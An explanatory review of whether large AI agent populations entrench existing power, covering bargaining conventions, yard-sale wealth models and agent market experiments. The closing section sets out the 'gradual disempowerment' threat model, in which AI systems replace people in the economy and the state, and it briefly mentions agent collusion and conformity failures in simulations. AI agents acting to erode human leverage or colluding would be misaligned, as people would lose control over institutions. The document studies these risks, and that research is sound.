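# Do large populations of AI agents reinforce existing power structures?

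## What the question asks, and how an answer could be measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its own, for example by looking for a product, negotiating over it and paying. Companies, governments and individuals increasingly give agents work they used to do themselves, such as buying, selling, setting prices and choosing partners. *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press article, describes how an agent can now put groceries in a cart and pay for them, though the retailer decides whether to let it in. Once many agents act for different people in the same markets, each one's offers change what the others can get. The question is how this affects existing differences in wealth and power overall.

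Suppose several thousand restaurants and several thousand vegetable suppliers each send an AI agent to an online wholesale market. Each restaurant owner tells the agent what the kitchen needs and the most it may spend, and each supplier sets a minimum price. After some weeks, a crate of tomatoes costs about $20 almost everywhere, payment is due after thirty days, and the restaurant bears the loss if the tomatoes arrive spoiled. The agents arrived at the price and the spoilage rule by reacting to one another's offers, without any person choosing either. Under the spoilage rule, every bad delivery moves a little money from restaurants to suppliers.

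### The basic terms

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It uses "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, which in the tomato market means the restaurant owner or the supplier. An agent population is a set of many agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or a model. The market's agents form a population, but a chatbot that answers millions of customers separately does not. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also makes this distinction, because such chatbots form no lasting relationships and have no influence on one another.

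An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour while the others keep theirs. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small market of 11 buyer agents and 11 seller agents, whose private price limits range from $0.75 to $3.25. At the equilibrium price of $2.00, which the agents were not told, exactly six buyers can afford to buy and six sellers can afford to sell. A buyer who values the good at $2.50 has no reason to offer more than $2.00, and finds no seller by offering less.

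A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each participant follows because it expects the others to follow it. Drivers making way for an ambulance can pull to the right or the left, as long as they all pull the same way. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule and another on the Indian rule and put them on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The choice of side favours nobody. Either version of the spoilage rule would also let trade go on, but each favours someone. An agent that asks for the version the others don't expect will probably lose the deal.

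The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails, and the side with the better one has more bargaining power. Say a supplier could sell a crate of tomatoes elsewhere for $18 and a restaurant could buy one elsewhere for $24. Any price in between suits both, and the midpoint is $21. If the supplier loses its other customer and could then get only $12 from a juice factory, the midpoint drops to $18, even though the tomatoes and the skill of the two agents haven't changed. Patience also gives a side bargaining power, because it can hold out for a better deal. In the bargaining experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buyer's agent took 40.2% of the gains on average when the seller was much more patient and 70.9% when the buyer was. The agents therefore carried their principals' advantages into the deal, but less strongly than standard bargaining theory predicts,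 under which the buyer's share would go from under 20% to about 90%.

### Persistence, amplification and transfer

A power structure is the existing distribution of wealth, bargaining strength and control over rules among people and organisations. Asking whether agent populations "reinforce" it involves three questions, which can have different answers.

Persistence is whether those who start rich stay at the top of the ranking and those who start poor stay at the bottom. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents that keep getting scarce appointment slots or bidding opportunities for their well-resourced users.

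Amplification concerns the size of the gap between top and bottom, which can double or halve while the ranking stays the same. Gaps usually widen through a feedback loop, in which an advantage at one step produces a larger advantage at the next. For example, a better agent wins better deals, and the profit pays for an even better agent. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as "agentic inequality". They worry that people with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate or exploit everyone else, especially where spending more on computation when an agent is used improves its performance.

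Transfer means that power moves to new holders. The company that supplies the model, the platform that hosts the trades, or the agents themselves may gain control that none of the original parties had. For example, a retailer that decides which shopping agents to admit has power over shoppers that it lacked when they shopped for themselves. Transfer to the agents themselves is harder to define. Lee and colleagues argue that the trading algorithms on today's financial exchanges make up a society of the firms that run them, because the programs rigidly execute strategies that those firms wrote. On that view, agents gain power only to the extent that they make decisions their principals did not.

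All three could also favour the weak. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the possible benefits of agent populations, including a more even distribution of what AI offers, so the length of their list of dangers doesn't show whether the dangers outweigh the benefits.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is each side's share of the gains from trade. If a buyer values a crate at $100 and it costs the seller $30, a sale creates a gain of $70. At a price of $65 they split the gain evenly, and at $45 the buyer gets $55 of it, or 79%. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this measure in a market of four buyer agents and four seller agents, changing only the rules of exchange. When sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or pass, buyers took 83.7% of the gains. When buyers posted the prices, they took 14.3%. Whichever side named the price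 tended to make an offer generous enough for the other to accept. The share has to be read together with the total, because in both versions the agents missed about a third of the available gains.

The standard measure of inequality across a whole population is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one holder has everything). If four people have wealth of 1, 1, 2 and 6, the gaps between the six possible pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing 16 by the number of people times their total wealth (4 × 10 = 40) gives a coefficient of 0.4. With only four people, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75, even if one person holds everything. Because this maximum is lower in small groups, coefficients from experiments with a handful of agents are not directly comparable with those of countries.

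Rank persistence is the degree to which people who start at the top or bottom stay there. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between people's ranks at two dates, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is completely reversed. The table shows the same four people in several possible futures.

| What happens | Wealth afterwards | Gini among the four | Rank correlation with the start | Held by a newcomer |
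|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's wealth doubles | 2, 2, 4, 12 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the richest gains | 1, 1, 2, 16 | 0.575 | 1 | 0 |
| The richest and one of the poorest change places | 6, 1, 2, 1 | 0.40 | −0.39 | 0 |
| A platform takes a tenth from each | 0.9, 0.9, 1.8, 5.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient does not reflect the holders' change of places, because it does not depend on who holds what. Neither measure includes the platform. Adding the platform as a fifth holder hardly helps, because the coefficient is then 0.396, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that nothing had happened.

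Transfer therefore needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is position in a network: how many partners a participant deals with, and how much of the business between others has to pass through it. Networks can become concentrated on their own through preferential attachment, in which participants with more connections gain new ones faster. If one seller has ten customers and another has two, and new customers choose between them in proportion to those numbers, the first gains five of every six. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents, for reasons such as speed, cost or bias, and that this could make some AI systems more central than anyone intended.

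### The comparison with people

Markets and institutions run by people are unequal too, so a high Gini coefficient in an agent market is not evidence that the agents caused the inequality. The useful comparison is with the same market run by people, with the same rules and starting positions.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) makes such a comparison for expert services, where the seller, like a car mechanic, knows better than the customer what needs fixing. It compares four seller agents and four customer agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with human subjects from an earlier experiment. In the version where customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, human sellers earned 2.65 per round and human customers 0.94. Agents given no special instructions about their goals earned 2.17 as sellers and 2.87 as customers. Business was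 also more concentrated among the agents, with 3.1 customers per active seller compared with 1.5 among the humans. Customers as a group therefore did better in the agent market, but most sellers had no work, so whether that market was more equal depends on the measure. Human sellers also had a fallback income of 1.6 that the agents lacked, which may account for part of the human sellers' higher earnings.

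Comparing agents with human traders also helps avoid reading too much into prices. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith ran the market with the $2.00 equilibrium with human traders. Their prices typically strayed from $2.00 by 11.8% in the first round and 3.5% in the fifth. When Struski and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents, those running the small model GPT-5.4 mini went from straying by 27.6% to 11.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agents ended at 28.1%, slightly worse than they began. Agents running the full GPT-5.4 raised or lowered their offers a cent at a time until the round ended, and averaged between two and four trades out of a possible six. Smith's figures come from one session and the agents' from ten runs per model, but the gap is wide. The small model's sellers got $2.33 in the first round because the agents had not found the going price, though an observer might suspect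 the sellers of keeping prices up together.

### Why good agents do not settle the matter

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that agents may not produce a good outcome for the group even if each one serves its principal faithfully, because their interaction can lead to behaviour that nobody could deduce from the individual agents. In the simulated electricity market of *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), every household's agent bid sensibly for its own side, but sellers' gains rose throughout the simulation while buyers' gains fell. When a simple trial-and-error rule set the bids instead, sellers also gained, but mostly because more electricity was traded, and buyers lost almost nothing.

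Other studies have found similar effects. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents which behave well alone can pull one another into lasting bad states by copying the majority. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies took over in groups of 64. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that the studies it reviews never established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, that is, faithful to what their principals want, before they met. This applies to much of this literature, so some of the trouble may have been in the agents from the start. The caution does not weaken the electricity market result, where the agents' pursuit of their own side's interest caused the shift.

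Hammond and colleagues sort group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). Inequality is not one of these failures, so an agent population can work exactly as its designers hoped and still widen the gap between rich and poor. For example, a market in which suppliers take the whole gain from every crate they sell to restaurants can be free of all three failures, because no restaurant could do better without a supplier doing worse.

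### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, for instance that equal traders under fair rules end up unequal. Such a proof doesn't establish whether real agents behave like the traders in the model. Arguments about institutions can identify who could write the rules, or which protections depend on people being slow and few, but they rarely include estimates of how large the effects would be.

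Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, since a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant. But their results generalise poorly, because they depend on the model and rules tested, and companies replace their models every few months. In the trading format where buyers and sellers post offers in turn, for example, Chupilkin found that GPT-5 agents realised 89.1% of the possible gains and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 35.2%. Most experiments are also small and short, and use no real money. Lee and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a full agent society, which they define as a large population of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives under shared rules and keep interacting over time.

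Records from deployed systems have the real stakes that experiments lack, but they seldom have a comparison group. A firm that adopts pricing software may differ from its rivals in other ways, and people and agents often act in the same market at once, so the agents' effect is hard to isolate. The easiest facts to check are who has agents and who controls access to the places where they trade. These facts show who is in a position to gain, but an advantage in access may matter little if agents pass on only part of their principals' strength, as they did in the bargaining experiments.

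## Formal models: how equal agents following fair rules can produce lasting inequality

The bargaining experiments with patient and impatient buyers showed that an agent can carry its principal's existing advantage into a deal. Formal models instead start with equal participants. In bargaining models, simulated players learn from experience how much to ask for, and an unequal split can become the convention between two groups that differ only in a label. In models of wealth exchange, traders win or lose on the toss of a fair coin, and one trader ends up with almost all the wealth. The players in these models are not AI agents and follow simple arithmetic rules. Whether AI agents would produce the same results depends on how they remember, how fast they learn and what they can observe about one another.

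### Unequal shares that nobody chose

Much of the later work builds on the model in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000). Two players each demand 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. If the demands add up to 100 percent or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The table gives the first player's share and then the second's.

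| First player's demand | Second demands 30 | Second demands 50 | Second demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three pairs of demands are equilibria: 50 and 50, 70 and 30, and 30 and 70. The demands in each pair add up to the whole pie, and neither player could gain by changing only its own demand.

Each player remembers what its last *m* opponents demanded, assumes that the next opponent will resemble them, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, without working out an equilibrium. With a small probability, called the error rate, it picks a demand at random instead. In the version with groups, each player also has a visible tag, such as light or dark, that is unrelated to skill or need. Players keep separate memories of light and dark opponents.

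Suppose a light player remembers its last ten dark opponents, of whom six made high demands (70), two medium (50) and two low (30). Asking for 30 always succeeds, so the player gets 30. Asking for 50 succeeds only against the four who demanded half or less, and averages 20. Asking for 70 succeeds only against the two who demanded low, and averages 14. The player therefore asks for 30. A dark player who remembers six low, two medium and two high demands from light players expects 30 from a low demand, 40 from a medium one and 42 from a high one, so it asks for 70. Each demand then enters the opponent's memory and makes the same pair of demands more likely next time. Neither player is biased against the other's group, and if their memories were swapped, the light player would ask for 70 and the dark player for 30.

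Axtell and colleagues ran the model with 50 light and 50 dark players, a memory of 20 and an error rate of 20%. Depending on the random starting memories, the population drifted towards one of three regimes. In some runs nearly everyone came to ask for half. In others a discriminatory convention formed. After 225 rounds of one such run, darks took 70 from lights in almost every meeting, while each group shared equally among its own members. The third regime is what the paper calls a fractious state, in which players switch between high and low demands and never learn to compromise. Many of their demands clash, and others leave part of the pie unclaimed. In a run without tags, players in this state averaged about a quarter of a pie each, half of what equal sharing would have given them.

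The regimes can also occur together. In another run, after 260 rounds, the darks shared equally among themselves and took the larger share when bargaining with the lights, while bargaining among the lights was still fractious. The lights therefore did worse both against the darks and among themselves, although every player was making its best reply to what it remembered.

### How long the long run is

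Axtell and colleagues prove that if agents have long memories, errors are rare and the population is much larger than the memory length, then in the long run the population will spend almost all its time at or near equal shares, both between the groups and within them, rather than in the other regimes.

Random errors dislodge a player from an unequal convention more easily than from an equal one. If players remember the last ten demands they met, a player who has previously met only medium demands is certain to stop asking for half only when five of the ten are high. A player who has been taking 70 from yielding opponents needs to remember just three medium demands before asking for half gives a higher expected return, 50 compared with 49.

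However, the time a population takes to reach equal sharing grows exponentially with the number of players and the length of their memory. With ten players, no tags, an error rate of 10% and a memory of 13, a population that started in the fractious state took more than 100,000 rounds on average. With a memory of 18, it took about a million.

Those figures are for the fractious state. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long a discriminatory convention lasts, because populations left it too rarely to study, even with ten players in each group and a memory of ten. Populations probably stay in it because the lights hardly respond if only a few darks begin to ask for half. A light who remembers only high demands needs seven medium ones out of ten before it stops asking for 30, so most of the darks would have to change at about the same time.

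An AI agent that bargains a thousand times a day would complete a million rounds in under three years, while no person will ever bargain that many times. Software could therefore reach the long run that favours equal shares sooner than people would. But the million rounds are for ten players, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of players, so in a market of several thousand the extra rounds would far outweigh any gain in speed. Axtell and colleagues note that population size matters much less when agents deal mainly with a few neighbours, because a small neighbourhood can switch to equal shares on its own.

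### Whether inequality emerges or only persists

*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch 2018) changes how players learn in the model and reaches a different conclusion. Each player keeps a score *J* for each of its three possible demands, based on what that demand has earned it, instead of remembering what opponents demanded. After every deal, the player multiplies all its scores by 1 − γ and adds the profit to the score of the demand it just made. It then chooses its next demand with probabilities proportional to exp(β*J*), so when β is large it nearly always makes the demand with the highest score.

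With γ at 0.05 and β between about 0.3 and 0.57, equal sharing was the only stable pattern. Above that range several patterns were stable, including a 70/30 split when there were two tagged groups. Populations reached this split only if one group's members already leaned towards high demands at the start, and never from unbiased random starting points. Weisbuch also never found a fractious state, and suspects that it results from the constant error rate in the original model. He concludes that such learning reinforces and stabilises discrimination but does not create it. He compares this with history, in which wars and invasions have often led to discrimination that long outlived them.

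In the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), by contrast, simulated players start with no memories and choose their opening demands by coin flip, yet many populations settle on unequal shares. As in the original model, players judge by what opponents demanded, so a chance run of early demands can look like the habit of a whole group. Whether inequality can arise without an initial imbalance therefore depends on the learning rule, but under both rules an existing imbalance tends to persist. In Weisbuch's version the unequal state is permanent, whereas in the original model random errors eventually end it.

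### Why the faster learner can end up with less

In the models so far, the two groups were the same size. Bruner (2019) found that if one group is smaller, it is more likely to get less, even though its members have the same skills and preferences as everyone else.

The reason is that the two groups learn at different speeds. Suppose 18 players belong to the majority and 2 to the minority, and they meet at random. A minority player meets someone from the majority in 18 of every 19 deals, while a majority player meets someone from the minority in only 2 of 19. The minority therefore learns about the other side nine times as fast. Early on, when nobody knows what to expect, a low demand is safe because it always gets the player something, and the minority learns this first. By the time majority players have much experience with the minority, they have mostly seen it make low demands, so their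 best reply is to ask for more.

Bruner named this the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can get the better share. O'Connor explains it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still adapt.

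In O'Connor's simulations with 20 players, a memory of ten and demands of 45, 50 or 55 percent of the pie, a large enough majority was nearly certain to end up with the bigger share. But when the low demand is only 10 or 20 percent, yielding is worth so little that the minority, who learn faster, do better to start with high demands and gain an advantage. This advantage is weaker than the majority's because most populations settle on equal shares when the options are so unequal.

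Several realistic additions to the model put the minority back at a disadvantage. One is risk aversion, which makes a small certain gain more attractive. O'Connor cites survey evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk averse, so this would hurt a minority more if it were already poor. Another is suspicion of strangers, which she modeled by letting some players open with a high demand the first time they met the other group. With a majority of 90% and a low demand of 30%, the chance that the majority ended up with more rose from 20% to about 85% as this suspicion increased.

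In the addition most relevant to existing power, O'Connor had some players bring in a norm from outside, the expectation that the majority should get more. The minority adapted to it quickly, before the majority had any reason to drop it, and the imbalance carried over into the new setting. This happened even when the low demand was 20 percent, where the minority would otherwise have had the advantage.

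In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) tested whether minority disadvantage emerges among human participants. In each of 14 sessions, they divided eight people into a group of six and a group of two. Participants were paired only with members of the other group, so the two minority members played in all 100 rounds and the majority members in 33 on average. Nobody learned that there were groups. In each round, both partners demanded either 4 or 6 out of 10, and they got nothing if both demanded 6. Part of the participants' pay depended on the results.

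In the last 20 rounds, the minority made the low demand 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The difference was only two percentage points in the first 20 rounds, so the gap grew with experience, as the theory predicts. But sessions varied widely, and only nine of the 14 went in the predicted direction. The p-value was 0.04 and the statistical power 0.58, which means an experiment of this size would miss a real effect of the measured strength 42% of the time. The researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They also left out the option of 5, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to even splits. The experiment is therefore evidence about which side gets less when the split has to be unequal, but it cannot establish whether people would have settled on an unequal split if an even one had been available.

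Group size is only one reason one side might react faster than the other. As O'Connor recounts, Young proved in 1993 that when two groups differ in how much they remember, the one with the shorter memory gets less in the long run. A few unusual demands are more likely to change the behavior of a player who remembers fewer past ones. The economist Edoardo Gallo later found, in theory and in an experiment with people, that groups whose members have fewer contacts to learn from also get less.

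### How existing power gets into a convention

In all these models, both sides get the same poor result if a deal fails. Real bargainers differ in what they get without a deal, which is called their disagreement point. LaCroix and O'Connor examined in *Power by Association* what happens when only a few members of a group have a good disagreement point.

In this model, players divide a pie of 10 by demanding 4, 5 or 6. Suppose a player remembers one medium and three high demands from its opponents. If it gets nothing when a deal fails, a low demand yields 4, a medium one 1.25 on average and a high one 0, so the player asks for 4. If it instead gets 4 when a deal fails (its disagreement point), the medium demand yields 4.25 on average, because each of the three failures still brings in 4. The player now asks for 5 without having threatened anyone, and its opponents remember the tougher demand.

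Those opponents then apply the lesson to others who carry the same tag. In simulations with two groups of five players, a single member with a better disagreement point made its whole group more likely to get the larger share, and the effect grew as that member's disagreement point improved. The other four members had no better disagreement points than the players they bargained with. The standard theory behind the midpoint rule in the tomato example predicts that two sides with equal disagreement points should split evenly, but in these simulations they often did not.

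The effect persisted when players could tell individuals apart. LaCroix and O'Connor tested this by giving each player a separate memory of every partner and letting it rely on its general experience only with partners it did not know well. The powerful members now did somewhat better than the rest of their group, but the rest still benefited. In a population of 40, the rest did almost as well as the powerful members until the disagreement point was so high that the powerful would never accept a low share.

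The effect also works against strong individuals in a weak group. When the researchers drew everyone's disagreement point at random, with an average of 3 in one group and 2 in the other, some members of the weaker group had better alternatives than the partners they met. They could still get the smaller share, because the convention between the groups favored the other group. In the tomato market, a few suppliers with a good second customer could improve the terms for all suppliers, and a restaurant with excellent alternatives could still face the standard spoilage rule.

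### Fair coin tosses that concentrate wealth

In bargaining models, players divide a new sum each time, so their past winnings don't affect the next deal. In the yard-sale model of wealth exchange, winnings accumulate. Two randomly chosen traders stake a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth, and a fair coin flip decides who gets it. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) interprets the amount that changes hands as the result of a pricing mistake. A trade of equal value makes nobody richer, but if one person overpays by $10, the other gains $10. The stake depends on the poorer trader's wealth because few people risk more than they own.

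Suppose one trader has $100, the other has $1,000, and the stake is 20% of the poorer trader's wealth. If the poorer trader wins and then loses, it goes from $100 to $120 to $96. If it loses first, it goes to $80 and then to $96. Either way it has lost 4%, and the richer trader has $1,004. Each toss is fair, so the poorer trader's wealth after two tosses still averages $100. But it is equally likely to have $144, $96, $96 or $64, so it is worse off in three cases out of four. After ten wins and ten losses, a trader that has stayed the poorer party throughout has about $66 left.

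The richer trader risked 2% of its wealth on the toss while the poorer one risked 20%, so the richer trader can survive a longer run of losses. Boghosian and two co-authors proved in 2015 that, without redistribution, the Gini coefficient in this model keeps rising towards 1, where one trader holds everything.

Wealth still concentrates when the bets favour the poorer trader. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a version of the model with 1,000 traders, in which the poorer party to each bet gains 20% of its wealth if it wins and loses 17% if it doesn't. After one win and one loss, it has 1.2 × 0.83 = 0.996 of its original wealth, a slight loss, and one trader ends up with practically everything. If all start with equal wealth, each has the same chance of being that trader.

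The result depends on how traders set the stake. If the payer instead hands over a share of its own wealth, inequality settles at a stable level, because the rich have far more to lose. But *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that no profit-seeking trader would deal with poorer partners on those terms. The result also depends on who can trade with whom. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) reports a proof by Börgers and Greengard that on many kinds of network, wealth concentrates only locally, with no two wealthy traders directly connected. Agents that search an entire market for partners would remove some of those limits.

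### When wealth condenses

No real economy has a single owner, so Boghosian's group added two forces to the model. The first is redistribution, which regularly moves everyone a fraction χ of the way towards average wealth, like a flat wealth tax whose proceeds are shared equally. The second is an advantage for the rich, of strength ζ, which biases the coin toss towards the wealthier trader in proportion to the gap in wealth. It represents advantages such as cheaper loans and better financial advice.

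Wealth condenses if ζ is greater than χ. A vanishingly small part of the population then holds a share of 1 − χ/ζ of all wealth. If ζ is smaller than χ, no such group forms. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, worked out how fast this happens. If *c* is the share at the very top, its rate of change is

*c* × [ζ(1 − *c*) − χ].

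While the top share is small, it grows at a steady percentage rate of ζ − χ. Growth slows as less remains to be won from everyone else, and stops when the share reaches 1 − χ/ζ.

Boghosian reports in Scientific American that the model best fits United States household wealth in 2016 with a χ of 0.036 and a ζ of 0.050. Putting these values into the formula gives a top share of 28%, which is a rough figure because the fitted model also has a third parameter for people in debt. The model matches the American data to within a sixth of a percent, but this is weak evidence that trade concentrates wealth in this way, because a smooth curve with three adjustable parameters can fit well for reasons unrelated to coin tosses.

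The form of the advantage also affects the outcome. An earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues gave the richer trader the same advantage regardless of the size of the wealth gap, and beyond a critical point one trader held all the wealth. In the later version, the advantage grows in proportion to the gap. The oligarch's share of wealth then rises gradually from zero as ζ increases past χ, and the oligarch coexists with a large population of ordinary traders.

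### From wealth to better agents and back

Several authors worry about a feedback loop in which people use their winnings to buy better and better agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that this loop could turn privilege into a class structure enforced by algorithms. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that some people may have no access to agents at all. The agent quality gap is the difference in results between principals that arises because one has a more capable agent, and later experiments measure it. The yard-sale model can show under what conditions such a gap would compound.

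In the model, ζ is the product of three quantities: the edge per deal, the stake as a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, and the number of deals in a year. Suppose a trader who is ahead by one average fortune wins 50.5% of tosses and loses 49.5%, an edge of 0.01. If the stake is 1% and people make 100 such deals a year, ζ is 0.01 × 0.01 × 100, or 1% a year. If redistribution runs at 2% a year, wealth does not condense until the number of deals exceeds 200 a year. If agents make 400 deals a year on the same terms, ζ rises to 4% and, by the formula, half of all wealth ends up at the very top, even though no one's agent has become better at trading.

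Better agents entrench the rich only if wealth buys a more capable agent, that agent wins more per deal, and the extra winnings widen the wealth gap faster than other forces narrow it. Evidence for the first two conditions does not establish the third. Taxes and subsidies apply on a fixed schedule, while agents can trade at any speed, so an increase in the number of deals could matter as much as a wider gap in agent quality.

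More trading can raise inequality even when a fair coin decides who gains from each trade. Boghosian and colleagues calculated in 2015 that when the rich have no advantage, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes 6.35 times as much redistribution per trade. By the same calculation, if people made 6.35 times as many trades, with the stakes of each trade and total yearly redistribution unchanged, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.25 to 0.50.

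Agents could also reduce inequality. If they only split the same business into smaller deals, the total at stake does not grow, ζ stays the same, and good and bad luck average out better. The stake represents pricing mistakes, so agents that help everyone find the right price would shrink it. Halving the typical mistake halves ζ and reduces the part of inequality that comes from luck. The effect on inequality therefore depends heavily on whether agents reduce mispricing for everyone or mainly for people who can pay for good agents. The model does not cover this difference.

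The yard-sale model probably overstates the advantage of the very rich, because it lets their edge grow without limit as the wealth gap widens. If the best agent on sale costs a few hundred dollars a month, a billionaire's is no better than a dentist's, and the edge stops growing somewhere in the middle of the distribution. If results keep improving as principals spend more on computation, as Hammond and colleagues worry, the assumption is closer to the truth. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that would reduce the edge in each deal: giving everybody a decent basic agent, and using credentials to let people's agents deal only with others of similar capability. The paper argues that a solution is unlikely to come easily, but also that agents could do a great deal to reduce the power of online platforms over their users. The model includes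 neither platforms nor production, so it cannot represent that benefit or any new wealth that agents might help create.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The bargaining models begin with players whose memories are empty or random, but language-model agents have been trained on a great deal of text about bargaining. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that an agent told it is taking part in a public goods game, a standard exercise in sharing, will probably recognise it. The same paper reports that populations of twelve agents running one language model reached different outcomes from run to run, so chance still plays a part.

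Agents' starting habits may favour equal shares. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), one simulated person offered another a share of 100 units, and both got nothing if the other refused. The average offer was 41, and recipients often refused low offers. If players in the demand game started with habits like these, they would mostly remember medium demands from one another, and asking for half would then be the best reply. But those agents were playing human survey respondents. An agent told to get the lowest price may start with very different habits. If it has also learned from its training text that certain kinds of people usually settle for less, it would resemble O'Connor's players who start with a discriminatory norm.

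Some AI agents are designed to keep records of past deals, and others to start afresh with each task. If Young's result carries over, the side with the longer record has the advantage. That would favour a large seller whose agents can draw on millions of past negotiations over a household whose agent can draw on a dozen. A provider could close that gap by pooling its customers' records. Little is known about how much deployed agents remember about the other side, or whose records they can use.

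AI agents differ more fundamentally from the players in these models in how fast they learn. A language model normally stays fixed between updates, so an agent adapts only through its instructions and the records it can read. An agent with unchangeable orders never to pay more than $20 is like the driver without a steering wheel. Its inflexibility would help its principal against flexible opponents but cause deals to fail when the other agent is equally inflexible. The very long waits before a convention changes depend on the assumption that each player learns from its own memory and makes errors independently. If most agents in a market run the same language model, one update could change them all at once and end a convention overnight, or start a new one. The company that issues the update would then have more power over how gains are divided than any player has in these models.

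Discriminatory conventions also need visible tags. Language-model agents seem to respond to them. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites several studies from the same year that report a human-like preference for one's own group, even when the groups are arbitrary. It is less clear which tags agents in real markets can see. Possible ones include the provider's name, a free or paid plan, and the size of the company behind an agent. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, no convention between groups can form without tags, so hiding such information might protect weaker principals. It would do little against the concentration of wealth in the yard-sale model, which needs no group labels. Inequality grows in that model because a loss of the same size takes a larger share of the poorer trader's wealth.

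## Arguments about institutions: whether delegation to agents weakens or strengthens ordinary people

The bargaining and coin-toss models leave out employers, courts, governments and elections, which decide much of who gets what in real economies. Some writers expect ordinary people to lose influence when AI agents take over the work inside and between these institutions, because the institutions will no longer need people. Others expect people to gain influence because agents will make it easier for them to bargain and organise.

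### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the pessimistic argument. It starts from the observation that the economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. It attributes this partly to voting, strikes and consumer choice, but argues that the larger reason is probably that none of the three systems can run without people.

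Companies need workers, and wages turn workers into customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Beliefs and customs also depend on people to pass them on, so those that badly harm a community tend to die out with it.

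A state's dependence on its people gives them leverage that they never have to use deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that traces public education and wider political rights to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Their example of weaker dependence is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to give citizens a say.

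The argument then supposes that AI replaces people in these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to. It would also make choices that people now make, such as which supplier a company uses or which product a household buys.

Competition puts companies and governments that delegate less to agents at a disadvantage. A company whose managers check every decision is slower than a rival whose agents act alone, and a government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind other states. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but not for software. Expecting software to replace people can speed up the change. If students expect software to take over translation, fewer will spend years learning it,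 and the resulting shortage of translators makes the software more necessary.

### How a loss in one area spreads

People who lose their wages could vote for a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only shifts the problem, because citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state. They lose the leverage taxpayers have, and the government gains leverage over them. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI-made media gains power over what they read and watch. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

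*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

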